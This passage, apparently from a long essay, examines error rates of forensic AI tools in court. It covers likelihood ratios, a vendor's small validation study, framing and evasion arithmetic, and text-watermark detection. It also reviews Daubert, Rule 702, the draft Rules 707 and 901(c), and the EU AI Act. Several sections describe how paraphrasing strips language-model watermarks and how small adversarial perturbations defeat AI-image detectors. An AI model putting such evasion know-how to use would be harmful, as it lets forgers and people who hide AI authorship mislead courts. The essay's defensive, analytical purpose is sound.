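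AI tools raise the same problem when they give no verdict on middling scores. A detector that gives a verdict on only 400 of 1,000 files and gets 396 right can be advertised as 99% accurate. Files that a tool fails to process belong in the table too. Negroni and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they left out the 3.24% of recordings whose pitch their software could not extract.

### Average rates and single cases

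Some critics of PCAST questioned whether every method needs a measured error rate. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) recounts that the National District Attorneys Association suggested that methods based on experience rather than science do not need validation studies. PCAST replied that it was unclear how else anyone could test them. The guide adds that having a second examiner repeat a comparison blind mostly shows whether the result is repeatable, not whether it is accurate. Repeating a comparison with the same software shows even less, because the program will usually make the same mistake again.

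An average error rate may not describe the case at hand. In the 2011 fingerprint study, five of the 169 examiners made all six false matches, so the average false-positive rate is too low for some examiners and probably too high for many others. Wrong exclusions were more widespread, with 85% of examiners making at least one. With software, much of the variation in error rates comes from the material examined. If a tool errs on 0.1% of clear pictures and 10% of blurred ones, and nine in ten test pictures are clear, its average error rate is about 1.1%, roughly a ninth of its rate on blurred pictures.

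The average error rate is a better starting point than an examiner's confidence, but a rate for similar material is better than either. However, narrower groups contain fewer trials. A study of 3,000 items divided evenly among 30 conditions has 100 in each, and even zero errors in one condition would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 3%. Voice recordings can differ in language, background noise, microphone, vocal effort and the speaker's health, so no study can cover every combination, and the laboratory has to decide which differences matter and test those.

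An error rate measured on the right material applies only if the examiner used the method that the study tested. Swofford and colleagues call this method conformance and separate it from method performance, which is how well the method distinguishes between the possibilities. An examiner who lowers the threshold, crops the picture first or installs a newer version of the tool can no longer rely on the published rate. The rate is also not guaranteed to hold if someone may have designed the evidence to fool the tool.

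### Categories or likelihood ratios

Examiners have traditionally reported results as categories such as "identification" or "exclusion", which are easy to understand but don't show how strong the result was. If the threshold is 0.80, a score of 0.801 counts as a match and 0.799 does not, although the two are almost equally strong evidence.

Supporters of likelihood ratios also want to keep the examiner's job separate from the court's. The examiner reports how strongly the comparison supports one hypothesis over the other. The court combines this with the rest of the evidence and decides how much certainty it needs, given the harm each kind of mistake would do. An examiner who declares an identification has already made part of that decision, often without knowing the other evidence.

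People easily misread likelihood ratios. Suppose a voice comparison gives a ratio of 1,000 in favour of the suspect, and 10,000 other men could equally well have made the call. The odds that the suspect made it are 1,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 9%. A juror who hears "1,000 times more probable" may conclude that he almost certainly did. European guidelines offer verbal equivalents, such as "extremely strong support" for ratios above a million, but people can misread these in the same way.

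Likelihood ratios can also look more exact than the data allow. If none of 300 different-speaker pairs scored as high as the pair in the case, such a score could still occur in about 1% of different-speaker pairs. The sample alone then supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 100. A fitted curve might produce a ratio of a million, but most of that would come from the shape assumed for the curve where there are no data. A laboratory can avoid this by capping the ratios it reports at what its sample supports.

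A reasonable compromise is for a laboratory to keep its categories of conclusion and report a likelihood ratio for each. The ratio is the category's frequency among same-source pairs divided by its frequency among different-source pairs. This shows how much weight each category carries, but a borderline match still gets the same ratio as a clear one in the same category.

### A company tests its own product

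*Evaluating the use of a novel expert system for interpretation of media authentication results*, a peer-reviewed study in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, tested Magnet Verify, software for checking whether media files are authentic. It compared the software's conclusions with those of 20 trained examiners on 14 video files whose history the researchers knew. Magnet Forensics, the software's maker, announced the study and a research programme in October 2026, in a press release carried by Forensic Focus as *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (2026).

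One strength of the design is its range of files, which included camera originals, edited files, social media content, AI-generated media and files meant to be difficult. Another is that it compared the software with examiners on the same files, which is fairer than comparing results from separate studies. On its page *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system*, Magnet Forensics summarises the paper's result as the software performing "22% better than a human".

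Fourteen files is a very small sample. Even if the software had made no mistakes, its true error rate on similar files could be as high as 19%. If it had got 13 right, its measured accuracy would be 93%, with a 95% interval from 66% to nearly 100%. The 20 examiners produced up to 280 answers, which show much about how examiners differ but don't increase the number of files tested. With five kinds of file, there are fewer than three of each on average, far too few to estimate a separate error rate for edited or AI-generated videos.

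"22% better" could mean a relative improvement or a gain of 22 percentage points. If examiners had been right 70% of the time, the software's accuracy would be about 85% under the first reading and 92% under the second. With 14 files, that is a difference of roughly one video. The figure also doesn't distinguish between wrongly calling a genuine video edited and missing a fake, which can have very different consequences.

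The study tested how well people and software interpret authentication data, which is only one step in an examination. It does not show how the software compares with an examiner who can also trace a file's origin or ask for the original device. Because some files were deliberately difficult, the result does not estimate the error rate in ordinary casework.

The company has an obvious interest in the outcome. The 2026 AAFS conference programme lists Brandon Epstein and Bertram Lyons as presenters of the work. Epstein works for Magnet Forensics and co-founded Medex Forensics, which Magnet bought in 2024. In *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*, Epstein argues that worries about training data, bias and explainability should fade once AI tools consistently produce correct evidence. That is a reasonable standard, but meeting it takes far more than 14 files. Peer review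 can catch flaws in the study's method, but the sample would still be small and the authors would still not be independent.

Independent tests can also be too small. Sanna and colleagues, who had no stake in Magnet's image sorter, found that it was not robust enough, but their groups of 50 pictures left wide margins of error. An outside laboratory could test Magnet Verify on several hundred genuine and several hundred manipulated videos that the company had never seen, and publish every result by file type.

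## What an error rate means when someone may have attacked the tool

Even a test with thousands of videos measures only how often a tool errs on the files the testers chose, while someone who wants to deceive the tool can look for a file it gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses 1% of fakes in testing. A forger with a copy of the detector can make several hundred versions of a fake, check each one, and send out only one that the detector misses. The detector will then be wrong about that file every time, despite its measured error rate of 1%.

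### Averages hide the attack that works

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard for testing detectors of masks and fake fingerprints, uses two imaginary systems to illustrate the problem. Testers try ten types of artefact on each system, 100 times per type. System 1 detects every attack with nine of the types and none with the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of attacks with each type. An attacker who discovers the tenth type gets past System 1 every time, but past System 2 only 15% of the time. System 1 is the better choice only if something stops attackers from using that type.

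More testing is of limited help against new attacks. In an ordinary biometric test, error rates should change little if the testers recruit a different group of people. But according to ISO/IEC, small differences in the material, thickness and moisture of a fake finger already produce tens of thousands of types, and even hundreds of thousands of trials would not give error rates that apply to the next new material. The worst rate in a test is therefore not an upper limit, since an untested attack may succeed more often.

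### The probability of an attack

The overall error rate combines two others:

overall error = (1 − p) × clean error + p × error under attack

Here p is the probability that someone attacked the item, and the clean error is the error rate on items that nobody attacked. Suppose a tool wrongly reports a match for 1% of untouched items and 90% of attacked ones. The overall error rate is about 1.9% if p is 1%, and 9.9% if p is 10%. For false positives, p is the share of untrue links that someone has tried to fake, while for false negatives it is the share of true findings that someone has tried to hide. These two values of p can be very different in the same case.

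An ordinary validation study measures only the clean error. A study that includes attacks also measures the error under those attacks, but not p, because the researchers decide how many attacks to include. For example, ASVspoof 5 has almost four fake utterances for every genuine one, but that ratio doesn't estimate the share of fakes among intercepted calls.

Anyone who wants a single figure has to assume a value for p. In *a-DCF*, Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) proposed such a figure for speaker verification. It adds up the rates of rejected true speakers, accepted strangers and accepted fakes, each weighted by the seriousness of the error and the assumed frequency of that kind of attempt. The researchers stress that these frequencies are the evaluator's assumptions, not a property of any dataset. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*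 uses official challenge settings, which assume that 5% of attempts are fakes and just under 1% come from strangers. Those values may suit a competition, but they don't show how likely a fake is in a particular criminal case.

### How possible framing limits a match

Suppose the sensor noise in the warehouse photograph matches the suspect's phone, and chance matches occur once in a million comparisons. If the phone took the photograph, a match is almost certain. The likelihood ratio is that probability, about 1, divided by the probability of a match if another device took the photograph, 0.000001, which gives about 1,000,000.

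Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 probability that someone framed the suspect by copying his phone's noise pattern into the picture, using a method that works half the time. If the phone did not take the photograph, the match could be due to chance or to framing:

probability of a match = 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

The likelihood ratio falls to about 2,000. If the odds that the phone took the photograph were 1 to 1,000 before the comparison, they are now about 2 to 1 after it, instead of 1,000 to 1.

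This calculation assumes that the phone almost always matches its own photographs, though a match rate of 90% would only lower the ratio to about 1,800. It also assumes that a failed attempt at framing leaves only the usual risk of a chance match. The 1 in 1,000 is the probability of framing if the phone did not take the photograph, not the share of all photographs that are forged.

The table gives the likelihood ratio for other values, again with a method that works half the time.

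| Chance matches | No framing | Framing probability 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 995 | 667 | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 167,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

When successful framing is much more probable than a chance match, the ratio cannot rise much above 1 ÷ (probability of framing × success rate). Using a tool with a thousand times fewer chance matches would then barely change the ratio. A test that exposed nine out of ten successful forgeries would help far more, because it would raise the limit from 2,000 to about 20,000.

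Agreement between several tools may not raise the limit either. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues showed this for police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They assumed that witnesses at a fair line-up pick the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if innocent, but that witnesses at a biased one pick the suspect 90% of the time in both cases. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of agreeing witnesses can raise it to 95%. If one in 10,000 is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because so much agreement suggests a biased line-up. One altered picture can deceive every detector built on the same model, such as CLIP, just as a biased line-up can mislead every witness.

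Requiring detection methods to agree reduces ordinary errors. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran five methods on 200 real photographs. Of these, 28% were called AI-generated by at least one method, but only 2% by two or more. Nobody had altered the photographs to look generated, so the improvement applies only to the error rate without an attack.

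### The same argument about DNA

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken made this point about laboratory error in DNA evidence in 2003. Courts wanted precise figures for how often two people share a DNA profile by coincidence, but rarely asked how often laboratories swap samples or misread results. Their formula includes both:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [random match probability + false positive probability × (1 − random match probability)]

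If one person in a billion has the profile, but the laboratory would wrongly report a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the likelihood ratio for a reported match is about 10,000 instead of a billion. According to *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, ratios around 10^20 are common in DNA cases. A ratio that large can describe how rare a profile is, but it measures the strength of a reported match only if laboratory errors are equally rare. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) puts the practical limit on the ratio for any reported evidence at around a million, and describes even a false-report rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 as generous in many applications.

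The framing calculation has the same form, with the probability of successful framing in place of the false positive probability. The workshop slides *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* list tampering alongside laboratory error. Repeating the analysis, however, protects better against error than against framing. A second laboratory may discover that samples were accidentally swapped, but it would confirm a noise pattern that a framer copied into a picture, because the pattern is there. A framer can also choose a victim whom other evidence already implicates, whereas a laboratory error does not depend on who looks guilty.

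### Is the attack probability just a guess?

One objection is that nobody knows the probability of framing. An expert in sensor noise is no better placed than anyone else to know who might want to frame the suspect, and readers could trust a made-up number too much because it appears in a forensic report. The defence could also suggest framing in every case, even without evidence.

This is a good reason for experts not to present one value as a scientific finding, but it does not justify reporting the figure of a million by itself. Anyone who treats that figure as the full weight of the match is assuming that the probability of framing is close to zero, which is also a guess, and the guess most favourable to the prosecution.

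The court may not need an exact probability of framing. It can ask how high that probability would have to be to change the conclusion. In the warehouse example, it would have to exceed about 1 in 500 to bring the ratio below 1,000. To judge whether that is plausible, the court can consider, for example, whether the owner had posted original photographs, who else had access to the phone and whether anyone stood to gain. Biedermann (2024) similarly argues in *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* that the false positive probability in the DNA formula should reflect the samples, their handling and the examiner's skill in that case, not a study's average.

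### Three ways to report a result

An examiner can report the result on the condition that nobody manipulated the evidence, and leave the probability of manipulation to the court. The examiner can then defend every number in the report, but the court may forget that a ratio of a million depends on that condition. The condition matters in voice comparison, where some of the clones that Malinka and colleagues tested received ratios in the same range as genuine recordings. This happened because the ratio compared only two explanations, that the suspect was speaking or that another person was. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* argues that examiners must now consider artificial generation as well. If a clone scores as high as the suspect's own voice, even a very large ratio cannot show which of the two was recorded.

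Another option is to report a range. If the probability of framing in the warehouse case is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio is between about 167,000 and 200. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) describes assessing uncertainty as critical before an expert gives a ratio to a court, although the assessment may be "difficult, or maybe even impractical". A range shows the uncertainty, but its ends are also assumptions, and one this wide may not help a court decide.

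The examiner can also report the tool's worst-case accuracy against a stated attacker, for example someone who has ten of the owner's photographs and does not know which checks the laboratory uses. Researchers can measure this without assuming how common attacks are. But the figure does not show how probable an attack was in the case, and it covers only the attack methods the researchers tried. If the stated attacker knows everything about the tool, many detectors will look useless, even in cases where nobody had that knowledge.

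The best approach is probably to tell the court both how strong the match is as evidence if the file is untouched and how easily, in the measured worst case, someone with realistic means could have faked it. The examiner can combine the two into a range, provided they label the probabilities of framing as assumptions.

### When the tool finds nothing

Evasion weakens negative results in the same way. In the large 2009 test, sensor-noise comparison missed 2.4% of true matches. If the warehouse photograph does not match the suspect's phone, the likelihood ratio in favour of another camera is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.024, or 42. Now suppose that one in five people who took such a photograph would try to remove the pattern, with a method that works 90% of the time:

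probability of no match = 0.8 × 0.024 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20

The ratio drops to about 5. The probability of one in five is much higher than the 1 in 1,000 for framing because a guilty owner has a motive and full control of the phone, while a framer needs a reason to target this person and access to suitable photographs. A negative result should therefore often be trusted less than a positive one from the same tool.

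### Watermarks as evidence

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output by favouring certain tokens. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, July 2026) examined whether detecting such a pattern is reliable enough for court. It tested three methods. KGW divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, redivides it after each token, and makes the model favour the green ones. Unigram uses one fixed division. Both detectors report a watermark if a text has far more green tokens than chance would produce. SynthID-Text, which Google uses, chooses tokens through a series of contests between candidates, and its detector can also answer "uncertain". The tests used an open-source version of SynthID-Text, so the results may not apply to Google's own system.

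For each method, they generated 30 texts of 50 tokens and had a small language model paraphrase each text up to 15 times. They kept only paraphrases close in meaning to the original.

| Method | Watermarked texts missed before paraphrasing | Paraphrased human texts flagged | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
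| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) | 58 of 59 |

The results in the last column are less certain than they look, because all the paraphrases come from the only 20 original texts that the detectors had recognised (nine KGW, five Unigram and six SynthID). If paraphrases of the same text tend to succeed or fail together, the results are consistent with up to 28% of KGW watermarks and 45% of Unigram watermarks surviving.

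Many of the misses before paraphrasing probably occurred because the texts were short. If half the vocabulary is green, the threshold for KGW and Unigram is 40 green tokens in a 50-token text (80%), but only 129 in a 200-token text (65%). All 24 SynthID misses were "uncertain" verdicts. Excluding them would lower the miss rate from 80% to zero, but the new rate would be based on only six texts.

Tamim and Khan found no stable error rate because the rates depend heavily on the attack and the configuration. The detectors always give the same text the same score, but their detection rates differ between studies. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, which they cite, detected 99.8% of unaltered SynthID texts and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing, whereas Tamim and Khan detected 20% of unaltered texts. Under a single type of attack, detection of KGW varied from 85.8% with one language model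 to 33.4% with another. An examiner often cannot know which model wrote a text or whether someone reworded it, and so cannot tell which of these rates applies.

However, paraphrasing a watermarked text leaves the watermark in the original, so the paper draws the wrong conclusion from one of its examples. In that example, a defence lawyer paraphrases a text that the prosecution says is AI-generated, and the prosecution supposedly loses its evidence because the paraphrase has no watermark. Easy removal makes a negative result weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. A positive result is weak evidence of AI authorship if human text can trigger the detector or if someone can forge the watermark, though Tamim and Khan did not test forgery. In their test, SynthID detected 20% of watermarked texts and flagged 5.4% of human texts, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

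When Ali tested OpenAI's use of SynthID in images, OpenAI's checker found no watermark in any of 200 real photographs, which puts the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate at 1.83%. It found a watermark in only 36 of 200 generated images (18%), largely because OpenAI began adding watermarks partway through the period when people posted the images. The absence of a watermark was therefore almost no evidence that an image was real. Ali did not test whether someone could add the watermark to a real photograph, so the result does not rule out framing.

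### A passing score for a poor detector

Tamim and Khan also propose a scheme that rates whether a method is ready for forensic use. It awards up to five points on each of 12 criteria, including robustness, peer review, efficiency and documentation. A method needs at least 40 of the 60 points and must pass three mandatory checks. KGW scored 37 and SynthID 35. Unigram scored exactly 40 and passed all three checks, which made it "conditionally" ready, although it missed 83% of its own watermarks and paraphrasing removed the rest.

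The scheme is unsound because strengths that have little to do with accuracy can offset important failures. A method with no points for robustness, detectability, quantifiability or reliability could still reach 40 with full marks on the other eight criteria. The three gates do not prevent this. One requires known error rates but not low ones. Another requires repeatable results, but a detector that always makes the same mistake would pass. The third rejects a method if attacks raise its detection score in 20% of cases or more, but sets no limit on how often attacks remove the watermark.

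The scheme also conflicts with the paper's main finding. All three methods pass the gate for known error rates, yet Tamim and Khan conclude that none has an error rate stable enough for a court. They present Unigram's pass as showing the limits of scoring, and recommend adversarial testing alongside the scorecard. But this particular failure could easily be fixed by adding a maximum miss rate to the gate, applied before and after the tested attacks, which would have rejected Unigram whatever its total score.

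## What courts and regulators ask of AI forensic results

Tamim and Khan's scorecard has no legal force. In a US federal court, a judge decides whether a jury may hear a forensic tool's result. The rules for this decision mainly concern reliability and do not mention attacks on the tool, so the parties have to raise that subject.

### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable scientific testimony from juries. It listed five factors for judges to consider, though a judge may give any factor little weight.

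Suppose the prosecution wants an expert to testify that SIDA, one of the detectors Li and colleagues attacked, classified the warehouse photograph as real.

| Daubert factor | Argument for admitting the result | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have tested the detector on pictures of known origin | Tests on unaltered pictures do not show how it handles altered ones |
| Peer review | Other experts have checked the study's method | They may not have asked for tests with attacks |
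| Known or potential error rate | It misses 0.5% of fully generated pictures | It misses 73.5% |
| Standards for using the method | The laboratory has a written procedure and a fixed threshold | The procedure may not include a check for attacks |
| General acceptance | Researchers widely use such detectors | Researchers also widely accept that attacks can defeat them |

The word "potential" helps the defence because a published attack shows what the error rate could be, even if nobody can prove that anyone attacked this photograph. The prosecution can reply that the 73.5% applies only if someone had the motive and skill to alter the picture, and that nothing in the case points to such a person. A judge would need to hear both rates to weigh these arguments.

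### Rule 702 since 2023

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four requirements for the judge to apply to expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has also stated that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions about the weight of the evidence, for the jury to decide.

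Under this change, a judge must now decide whether a detector with a known weakness is reliable enough before admitting its result, rather than admitting it based on the 0.5% miss rate and leaving the 73.5% for cross-examination.

The fourth requirement is probably the hardest to meet. The expert would be applying a method tested on unaltered pictures to one that somebody may have altered, and would need a reason to think that nobody did. A copy taken directly from the phone, with records that fit the time and place, would give the expert a better reason than a file that arrived by email. The expert could also need the original file to meet the requirement of sufficient data. But the possibility of an attack would probably not keep the result out, because the prosecution has to show only that the method is more likely than not reliable.

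### AI results without an expert

Rule 702's reliability test applies to expert witnesses, so a party could avoid it by presenting AI results without an expert. For example, an officer might run a face search and bring the printout to court without knowing how the software works. Rule 901, the general rule on authentication, sets a much lower standard, and under Rule 902(13) a written certificate can replace a witness for some computer records.

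The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8-1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

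The published version of the proposed rule applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence". Many commenters found this term too broad, so the committee changed it to "artificial intelligence" in May 2026. It also added a duty to notify the other side and a requirement that an expert normally establish reliability, though "in exceptional circumstances, the court may rely upon other proof". The committee preferred this version to one without the exception and another that also required the expert to testify at trial.

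Under a draft note to the rule, judges should consider whether the training data represents the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the tool in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the tool reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless an expert can show how the tool was trained and that its error rate is low.

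The note does not mention attacks. But if the suspect controlled the phone and had a motive to manipulate the evidence, a lawyer could argue that a validation study without attacks was not done under "similar circumstances."

### Arguments over Rule 707

Supporters say courts already face the problem. At the May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said defenders were seeing such evidence in their cases. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a judge could currently admit such a tool's conclusion through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

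The Department of Justice thinks the problem has not yet arisen and that judges can already require an expert when they need one. It also worries that the rule would cover familiar technologies that combine AI with other software. The definition matters for camera attribution, for example, because only some versions of the technique use a neural network, so the rule might cover one laboratory but not another doing the same job.

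A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected to the standard itself, arguing that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, replied that a separate standard would subject the same AI result to two different tests whenever an expert relied on it.

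The Washington Legal Foundation supports the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries, but argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the published text would let in more of it. The revised draft partly addresses this by normally requiring an expert, but its exception is still a concern for tools that may be attacked. The draft note gives convincing validation tests with a low error rate as an example of proof that could replace an expert, and those tests may have included only untouched files. Without an expert, the defence would have nobody to cross-examine about what the tests left out.

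Even so, the case for some rule of this kind is strong. Offering a result without an expert to explain it should not make it easier to admit, because the expert's absence does not make the result more reliable.

### Who must prove that a recording is genuine

Rule 707 concerns evidence known to come from an AI tool, whereas draft Rule 901(c) concerns evidence that may secretly be AI-generated. At present, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in the video can be enough, even though the witness may also recognise them in a good deepfake.

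Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other party must then persuade the judge that the item is "more likely than not authentic". A bare claim that the warehouse photograph is a deepfake would not be enough. But if the defence showed that the suspect was abroad that evening, the prosecution would have to prove the photograph genuine by the higher standard. If the judge admitted it, the defence could still challenge it before the jury.

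The committee disagreed about how hard the first step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could produce evidence of a fake that nobody can detect. Furman worried that a defendant might meet the requirement fairly easily by swearing that he was not the person in the video. The commentary *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight kinds of supporting evidence that Capra later proposed naming in the note. Most concern a file's history, such as anomalous metadata or a missing original, and at most two concern what a person can see or hear in it.

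A party could also offer a detector's result as evidence that a photograph is fake, which would give it a reason to try several detectors. If five detectors each had the 16% average false-positive rate from the *REALIS* study and erred independently, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would flag a genuine photograph. The true figure would probably be lower because real detectors often make the same mistakes. A judge should still ask how many detectors the party tried and what results the others gave.

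The draft would not cover forgeries made without generative AI. If someone used ordinary editing software to paste a suspect into a photograph and then copied his phone's sensor noise into it, the lower standard would still apply. Several committee members asked why the method of forgery should matter. Capra answered that generative AI makes fakes easier to produce and harder to detect, and that a broader rule would disturb settled law, for instance on social media evidence.

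### Fifteen judges and a false indictment

Federal judges have rarely had to decide disputes over alleged deepfakes. A survey in the May 2026 papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drew responses from 931 judges, 45% of those asked. Only 15 reported that a party had challenged an image, video or recording as a deepfake. Five of those 15 wanted to amend the rules, compared with 55% of the judges who had not had such a case. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience makes judges less worried, but the survey gives little support for the view that existing rules have already failed.

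The survey also identified a Texas case in which an informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and no court ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, at the sentencing hearing in *United States v. Hernandez*, after the informant had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

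Nobody has shown that the informant used generative AI. The judge mentioned the case in response to a survey that defined deepfakes as AI-generated, but the agency described the evidence only as false. Brinsa points out that the public record contains no sign that a forensic examination exposed the false evidence.

The case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment, but it is a poor argument for Rule 901(c). The rule would apply only if generative AI had made the evidence. It also could not have prevented the indictment, because the rules on authentication do not bind grand juries, which decide whether to indict. To prevent it, investigators would have had to check the material before relying on it.

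### After the October meeting

In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish either draft and to consult technical experts and practising lawyers first. Its October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material.

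Both work on systems for labelling AI-generated content, which would become more valuable if detection failed. Even so, current detectors miss a large share of fakes at strict thresholds, which is consistent with their warning. But no test can fully establish Anderson's prediction, and a detector that catches only some fakes can still help a court if someone has measured its errors on similar files.

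Neither draft was in force after the meeting. Five days later, Brinsa described Rule 901(c) as a working draft the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, so the prospects of both drafts look uncertain. Furman had told the committee in May that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 1, 2028, even if published that summer. Publication in 2027 would presumably move the earliest date to December 2029. Until a new rule takes effect, judges have to rely on the existing rules, including Rule 702 when an expert presents the result.

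### The English code and ISO 21043

England and Wales regulate forensic laboratories more closely than the use of their results in court. The Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. For the activities it covers, a laboratory must establish what the users of its results need, validate the method against those needs and record the outcome. The laboratory must use test material that represents real casework, and it must also test any previously untested method on difficult material to stress it. A court may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically exclude the evidence.

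ISO 21043 is an international standard for forensic science as a whole. Its five parts cover vocabulary, the recovery and storage of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The part on interpretation has examiners weigh their findings under competing hypotheses, which is the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio. One of these hypotheses can be that the evidence was manipulated, for example with a copied noise pattern. The standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or accreditation body requires it.

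### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool itself, classifying an AI system as high-risk if police or prosecutors are meant to use it "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" in criminal cases. This clearly covers an authenticity detector. It is less certain to cover a content sorter, because a sorter finds evidence rather than assessing its reliability, and the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. Face searches fall under a separate high-risk category for biometric identification.

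Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against manipulated training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act lists adversarial examples as one such input, and the wording seems broad enough to include instructions planted in material that a language model reads.

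These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

| Rule or standard | Accuracy and validation | Attacks on the tool |
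|---|---|---|
| Daubert and Rule 702 | Reliable method, reliably applied | Not mentioned, but a party can raise them |
| Draft Rule 707 | Same standard, with validation in similar circumstances | Not mentioned, but a party can raise them |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | No requirements for tools | Covers fabricated evidence, not attacks on tools |
| Forensic Science Regulator's code | Validation on realistic and difficult material | No specific attack test |
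| ISO 21043 | Sound methods and interpretation | No specific attack test |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, stated to users | Protective measures where appropriate |

Article 15 comes closest to requiring tests against attackers, since a developer can hardly show that a system resists adversarial examples without trying some. But it sets no maximum success rate for attacks and doesn't specify which attacks to test, so a developer could test only weak ones and call the system resilient. The ISO/IEC standard for detectors of masks and fake fingerprints is much more specific. It has testers report the result for the type of attack that the detector handles worst.

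## Software checks that flag an unreliable result

The legal rules rarely specify how a laboratory should notice that a tool has failed on a particular file. Some software can help by estimating how far an examiner should trust the detector's answer about the warehouse photograph, without deciding whether the photograph is genuine. The triangle test, mask detectors and prompt injection detectors each target one kind of attack, but the five checks below work with almost any tool that produces a score.

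### Input quality

The simplest check uses only the file itself. Software measures the file's resolution, blur, noise and compression, and warns the examiner if any of them is outside the range in which the laboratory validated the tool.

The laboratory has to set this range separately for each detector. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compressed real and generated pictures to different JPEG qualities and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on generated ones.

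| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 74.2% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| CuRe (the paper's own) | 92.8% | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The software should flag a photograph saved at quality 50 if the laboratory uses the DDA detector, but a warning is hardly needed with CuRe. *DailyBench* (2026) also found that detectors generally lose accuracy as compression increases, especially between qualities 90 and 50.

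Deliberate attacks usually pass this check because they barely affect quality. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) changed fake pictures by up to three brightness levels. Changes of three or four levels were generally enough to make the detectors no better than guessing, yet the pictures changed by up to three levels kept a structural similarity of about 0.96 to the unaltered versions, where 1 means identical. An examiner could not measure this similarity without the forger's unaltered version.

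### Distance from the training data

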